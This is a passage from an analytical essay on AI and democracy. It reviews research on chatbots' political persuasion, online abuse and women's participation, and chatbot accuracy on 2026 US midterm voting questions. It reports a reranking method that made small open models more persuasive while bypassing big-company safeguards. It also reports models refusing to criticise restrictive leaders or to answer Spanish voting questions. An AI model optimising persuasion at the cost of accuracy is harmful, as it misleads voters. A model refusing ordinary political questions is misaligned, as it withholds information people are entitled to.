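|---|---|---|
| Model scale | Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Developer's post-training | Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart | 3.50 |
| Post-training for persuasion | Open models with and without a system that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.32 |
| Prompting | Told to use facts and evidence, or told only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
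| Personalisation | With and without information about the user | 0.43 |

Post-training is further training after a model has learned from a large body of text. To train for persuasion, the researchers built a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the second model chose among them. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and avoid whatever safeguards the large companies impose. The same method added much less to the commercial models.

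The personalisation result is directly relevant to Margetts's essay. In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (2024), an interview with Hackenburg and Margetts, Hackenburg guessed that targeting might work better in a conversation, where a model has more opportunity to use information about the person. The models in the later study were given people's starting opinions and their reasons, and in some versions nine demographic and political facts as well. No method of personalising added more than a point. The average gain of 0.43 was statistically significant and falls within the range that the 2024 experiment could not rule out. None of the methods used personality data, so Teeny and Matz's second objection remains unanswered.

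### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate, using a model whose ratings they validated against those of professional fact-checkers. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the old one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the newer version was told to use facts and evidence, that share fell from 78% to 62%.

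False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Even so, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combination of settings, which shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. Presumably a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

### Newer models

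Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that chatbots can persuade people, but they complicate the explanation of why. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Talking to a chatbot raised the share who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. These figures are changes in the share of people in favour, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale. The video lasted under a minute and the typical conversation had seven exchanges, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra time.

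Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Telling a model to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

Margetts also co-wrote *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare, but AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters on transcripts of their own conversations and on the AI's methods did not close the gap. It closed when the researchers slowed the AI to human typing speed and limited it to human-length messages. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

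The effects faded a great deal. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Five to ten months after the expert comparison, AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Margetts's 2024 conclusion about targeting has held up well. Personal data adds so little to persuasion that a party would do better to improve its general argument. Her conclusion does not extend to conversation, where a chatbot can shift political opinions by around ten points in a few minutes. Whether that could change an election depends on how many voters would talk to a chatbot and what they do afterwards.

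### From an opinion to a vote

Suppose a party offers a chatbot that argues for one of its policies in a constituency with 50,000 voters. The figures below for reach, engagement and how often a changed opinion changes a vote are illustrative assumptions. The other two figures are rounded from the *Science* study.

- **Reach (assumed):** 20% of voters see the invitation, which is 10,000 people.
- **Engagement (assumed):** 5% of those have a full conversation, which is 500 people.
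- **Opinion shift (measured):** 10 points on average.
- **Persistence (measured):** 40% of the shift is left after a month, when people vote.
- **Opinion to vote (assumed):** each remaining point of opinion raises the party's vote share among these people by a quarter of a point.

500 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 5 votes

That is one vote in every 10,000. If the invitation reached 80% of voters and a quarter of them took it up, the party would gain 100 votes, enough to decide a very close seat. If the conversations took place ten months before the election, about 14% of the effect would remain, and the original five votes would fall to fewer than two.

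The engagement figure is the most doubtful, because the experiments paid people to take part. Margetts remarked in the 2024 interview that "in general, people prefer shopping to politics". *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seeking information, writing and processing documents make up 89.5% of users' requests in political exchanges. Few people seem to look for an argument. But someone who asks a chatbot about tax policy has already started a conversation, and Chen and colleagues worry about what would happen if a malicious group controlled the chatbot.

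How changes in opinion affect votes is hardly better understood. Argyle and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to support a candidate who shared the chatbot's position moved about as much as their opinions did. That would justify a figure larger than a quarter, but real candidates also have parties and records, which voters may weigh too.

A single multiplier may be the wrong approach. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which Margetts did not co-author, measured whether people signed real petitions after talking to a chatbot. Signing rose by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people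 who already supported it.

The worked example leaves out this second effect. A chatbot that gets a party's existing supporters to vote could win votes without changing anyone's mind. Petition signing is one of the low-effort political acts that Margetts studied for years. Voting takes more effort, so the petition results don't necessarily apply to turnout.

Voters may also be warier of a party's chatbot than paid participants were of an unnamed partner. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an American experiment in which the strongest warning about political bias, given before a short conversation with ChatGPT, reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. A similar drop would leave the party in the example with between three and four votes.

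## Online abuse, political participation and reliable public information

In her 2024 essay, Margetts also writes that AI could reinforce negative persuasion, her term for abuse that drives people out of politics, by producing abuse and threats in bulk. Abuse makes people afraid, whether they receive it or see others receive it. Some of them then keep their opinions to themselves or decide against standing for office, so abuse can influence politics without changing anyone's mind. The people who still take part become a narrower group, presumably one less easily deterred by abuse.

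### Abuse in the 2024 campaign

Margetts calls abuse a longstanding concern in British politics that worsened during 2024, especially after Elon Musk took over Twitter and renamed it X. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so the takeover alone cannot explain a change in 2024. She cites a claim by the NGO Global Witness that ten accounts spread 60,000 posts with 150 million views during the election. That is an average of 2,500 views a post. The posts included disinformation and conspiracy theories as well as hate speech, so the total number of views is a poor measure of how much abuse people saw.

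Candidates' own accounts are more useful. In an Electoral Commission study, women who stood in the May 2024 elections said online threats against them had got worse. But a survey of candidates leaves out people who decided not to stand because of the threats, and those people matter most to Margetts's argument.

She says it is unclear whether AI generated the abuse, and again adds "yet". At least some AI-made abuse existed. The Alan Turing Institute's evidence to Parliament cites a June 2024 BBC report on a deepfake smear network on X, whose victims included the Labour politician Wes Streeting. One network doesn't show how much of the total was AI-made, and no count for 2025 or 2026 has been found. A threat is probably just as frightening if a person wrote it, but the difference matters for policy because restrictions on AI models would achieve little if people still write most of the abuse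 themselves.

### Women and political opinions online

The essay's main evidence on fear is a Turing Institute finding that 77% of women were uncomfortable expressing political opinions online. It comes from a survey that Margetts co-wrote. Stevens, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*, questioned 1,992 UK adults in June 2023, in a sample designed to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They found that 23% of women were comfortable, compared with almost 40% of men. (A preliminary report on the same survey, by Enock, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding gender differences in experiences and concerns surrounding online harms*, gave 24% for women.)

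The essay says only that "far more" women than men were uncomfortable talking about politics online. The gap was large, at about 17 points, but just over 60% of men were uncomfortable too.

Margetts adds that men experience similar levels of abuse. Men and women do see roughly similar amounts, but the amounts they receive differ more. About 22% of men said they had been trolled directly, twice the share of women, and men also reported more threats of physical violence. Women reported more misogyny, cyberstalking and unwanted sexual images.

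Women were nevertheless more afraid of all fifteen harms. For example, 47% of women feared trolling, compared with 28.5% of men. Stevens and colleagues suggest that women may receive less of some kinds of abuse because fear has already made them more careful. That would fit Margetts's account and mean that counts of abuse understate the problem. The researchers also acknowledge that women may simply be more willing to admit fear.

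Some evidence supports the idea that fear of online harms leads people to stay silent. Among people with at least some fear of these harms, 59% of women and 41% of men said it made them less likely to share opinions. After the researchers adjusted for gender, age and internet use, people who feared trolling had 39% lower odds of being comfortable posting about politics. But a single survey cannot establish whether the fear came before the reluctance to post, and a dislike of political arguments might cause both.

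In the survey, 65% of women attributed these fears to the media, 35% to a public figure's experience and only 30% to their own. Abuse of a few prominent women can apparently frighten many others who have never received any. Publicising the problem may therefore spread the fear further, much as Margetts thinks warnings about deepfakes spread distrust.

The survey supports the part of Margetts's argument that links online harms to how comfortable people are with posting. It does not support the parts about AI, because none of the fifteen harms was specific to AI, or about willingness to vote or stand for office, which it did not measure.

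### Getting good information out

At the end of the essay, Margetts says the priority should be getting "good" information about democracy to people, instead of leaving this to the market. The quotation marks are hers, and she does not say who should do this or how. Her proposal responds to her fear that people will stop trusting even the date of an election. It does little about abuse, because accurate voting information does not protect candidates from threats. Her older support for regulating platforms is more relevant to that problem.

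Her academic work on nodality gives more detail about what this capability might involve. Nodality means being central and visible in a society's information networks. The political scientist Christopher Hood listed it in 1983 as one of four tools of government, along with legal authority, money and organisation. In *How rediscovering nodality can improve democratic governance in a digital world*, Margetts and John (2024) argue that scholars have largely neglected it since.

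Governments used to have nodality almost automatically. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024), a paper on British MPs and journalists on social media, likens government to a water mill at the centre of society's information networks. People had to get tax rules or polling dates from an official source, or from a newspaper that had done so. Now campaign groups, journalists, individual politicians and ordinary citizens can become central too. Platforms also compete for attention and decide what their users see first.

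Margetts and John argue that this is not only a loss for government, because citizens' nodality can strengthen the government's own, partly by challenging it. Suppose a resident posts that the council's website gives the wrong address for a polling station. If the council notices and corrects the page, its information improves and more people see it. If nobody at the council is watching, the wrong address stays up, and a false post about a closed station would also go unanswered. Public bodies therefore need to follow what people are saying and reply in the same places, which takes more staff than maintaining a website.

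### Who decides what is good

A public body can reasonably take charge of questions with one right answer and an obvious official source, such as when an election is or what identification a voter must bring. Claims about a party's tax plans are much harder to handle, and in the 2024 campaign the prime minister himself made the disputed claim.

Margetts's remedy is hard to read as a call for ministers to decide what is true, because in later work Dunleavy and Margetts write that political or administrative elites "frequently originate misinformation" and describe the UK government's Covid-19 information as generally poor. An independent body, such as an electoral commission or a statistics regulator, is a more plausible supplier of reliable information, although somebody would still have to appoint its members and set its remit.

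Distrusted governments can probably still supply simple facts, such as the date of an election. The poll in Margetts's essay asked whether politicians tell the truth in a tight corner, and people who say no may well believe the date on their polling card. They are more likely to believe it if local newspapers and the opposition parties give the same date. People will believe the government much less on any question about its own record.

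Governments can also influence the output of AI companies' products. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study that found major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. A commentary in The New Republic argues that a vague US order against "woke AI" acts as a standing threat, and that companies over-comply rather than find out what it means. This is opinion, but the mechanism is believable, and it would let a government shape political information without publishing any itself.

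### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

The 2026 US midterms tested how reliably chatbots pass on public information. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote when the question was about judicial races or ballot measures.

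The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, using questions taken word for word from Google's search suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics given in October were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. When researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

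The services differed enormously. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If the sample was spread evenly over the seven services, the average for the other four (three from Google, plus Perplexity) was about 7%:

(7 × 13.9 − 33 − 25 − 10) ÷ 4 = 7.3

The headline 14% therefore describes someone who picks a chatbot at random, which nobody does.

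Anthropic had found in its own tests that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, but it did not measure by this whether the answers were right. Schaul and Duncan, of The Washington Post, found that searching could cause errors. They had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. Many mistakes came from websites that had wrong information and seemed to be partly AI-written. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate seat that was not up for election, and the chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time. Writing a full guide to every race is harder than answering a question about a deadline, so these results are not directly comparable with Gardner's.

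Nix (2026) had reported a worse figure in September in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, from a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer can still be accurate, which may account for some of the difference. MIT researchers told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early to draw definite conclusions about accuracy or bias.

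These errors support the case for Margetts's remedy but also show a problem with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information, yet the Post still found significant errors in the chatbots' answers. Public bodies would also have to check what chatbots tell people, and companies would have to correct the mistakes.

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally use a curated, verified database instead of the whole internet. He also asked what the alternative to AI tools was, since few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. He said he would have recommended an ordinary web search a year earlier, but the AI tools had been getting more accurate.

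Gardner's figures cover only AI services, so they cannot show whether voters would have done better with a search engine. Chatbots did fairly well on a different task in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), correctly debunking false narratives about three-quarters of the time. It may be easier for a chatbot to debunk propaganda that fact-checkers have already exposed than to give a county's current rules on postal ballots, which change and which few websites discuss.

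### What AI could improve

The abstract of the January 2026 lecture covers both dangers and benefits. Margetts says researchers point to hyper-personalised content, AI-powered disinformation, extremism, polarisation, declining trust in institutions and a possible weakening of the state's information capacity. Her own experiments give some reason to doubt the danger of hyper-personalised content, since personalisation added little to persuasion. The weakening of the state's information capacity is close to a loss of nodality.

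She then cites emerging evidence from several groups of researchers that generative AI can help to improve "democratic interaction". Tessler and colleagues had a language model draft statements that people with different views could share, and participants preferred them to statements by human mediators. Costello and colleagues showed that conversations with a chatbot can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. That benefit depends on the same persuasive ability that makes political chatbots worrying. In the abstract, Margetts proposes a research agenda for measuring both the benefits and the dangers, but does not say whether the benefits are greater.

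Dunleavy and Margetts make a fuller case in their May 2026 paper. They draw on republican theory, a tradition in political philosophy which holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, so citizens must constantly watch officials. Jeremy Bentham imagined a "Public Opinion Tribunal" of everyone who takes an interest in public affairs, but this kind of scrutiny used to take ordinary people far too much time. Now a person can post a photograph of a failing service, and others can add their support through tiny acts of participation. Language models help with the paperwork. A parent could ask one to compare a council's school transport policy with the letter refusing her child a place. Dunleavy and Margetts think this can counteract officials' monopoly of information and expertise.

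Their table lists eleven republican virtues alongside the possible downsides. Ill-informed and malicious people get the same cheap tools as everyone else. Constant unfounded criticism may encourage cynicism and populism, or make governments too timid to take difficult decisions. A "shame society" may make public office less attractive. Platform owners can use their algorithms to bury opinions they dislike, and some people will lack the money or skill to use chatbots at all. Without proper regulation, digital technology may even help malign actors more than it helps others.

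The paper answers that these threats exist whether or not citizens keep watch, and that vigilance works well in properly regulated democracies. Yet two of its leading examples, the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and the reaction to killings by immigration agents in Minneapolis in early 2026, come from the United States, which it treats as poorly regulated and backsliding. Perhaps vigilance can work in worse conditions than the theory requires. Some of the supporting evidence is also thin. An argument about well-informed citizens should have a better source than large language models for its estimate of 600 million blogs worldwide.

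Dunleavy and Margetts count the fear of a "pile-on", in which many people criticise someone at once, as an incentive to behave well online, but this fear can also keep people quiet. In the Turing survey, 22% of women were comfortable challenging content they disagreed with, compared with 40% of men. If the same pattern holds for challenging officials, those officials will hear disproportionately from men. Seeing pile-ons may also discourage women from standing for the council.
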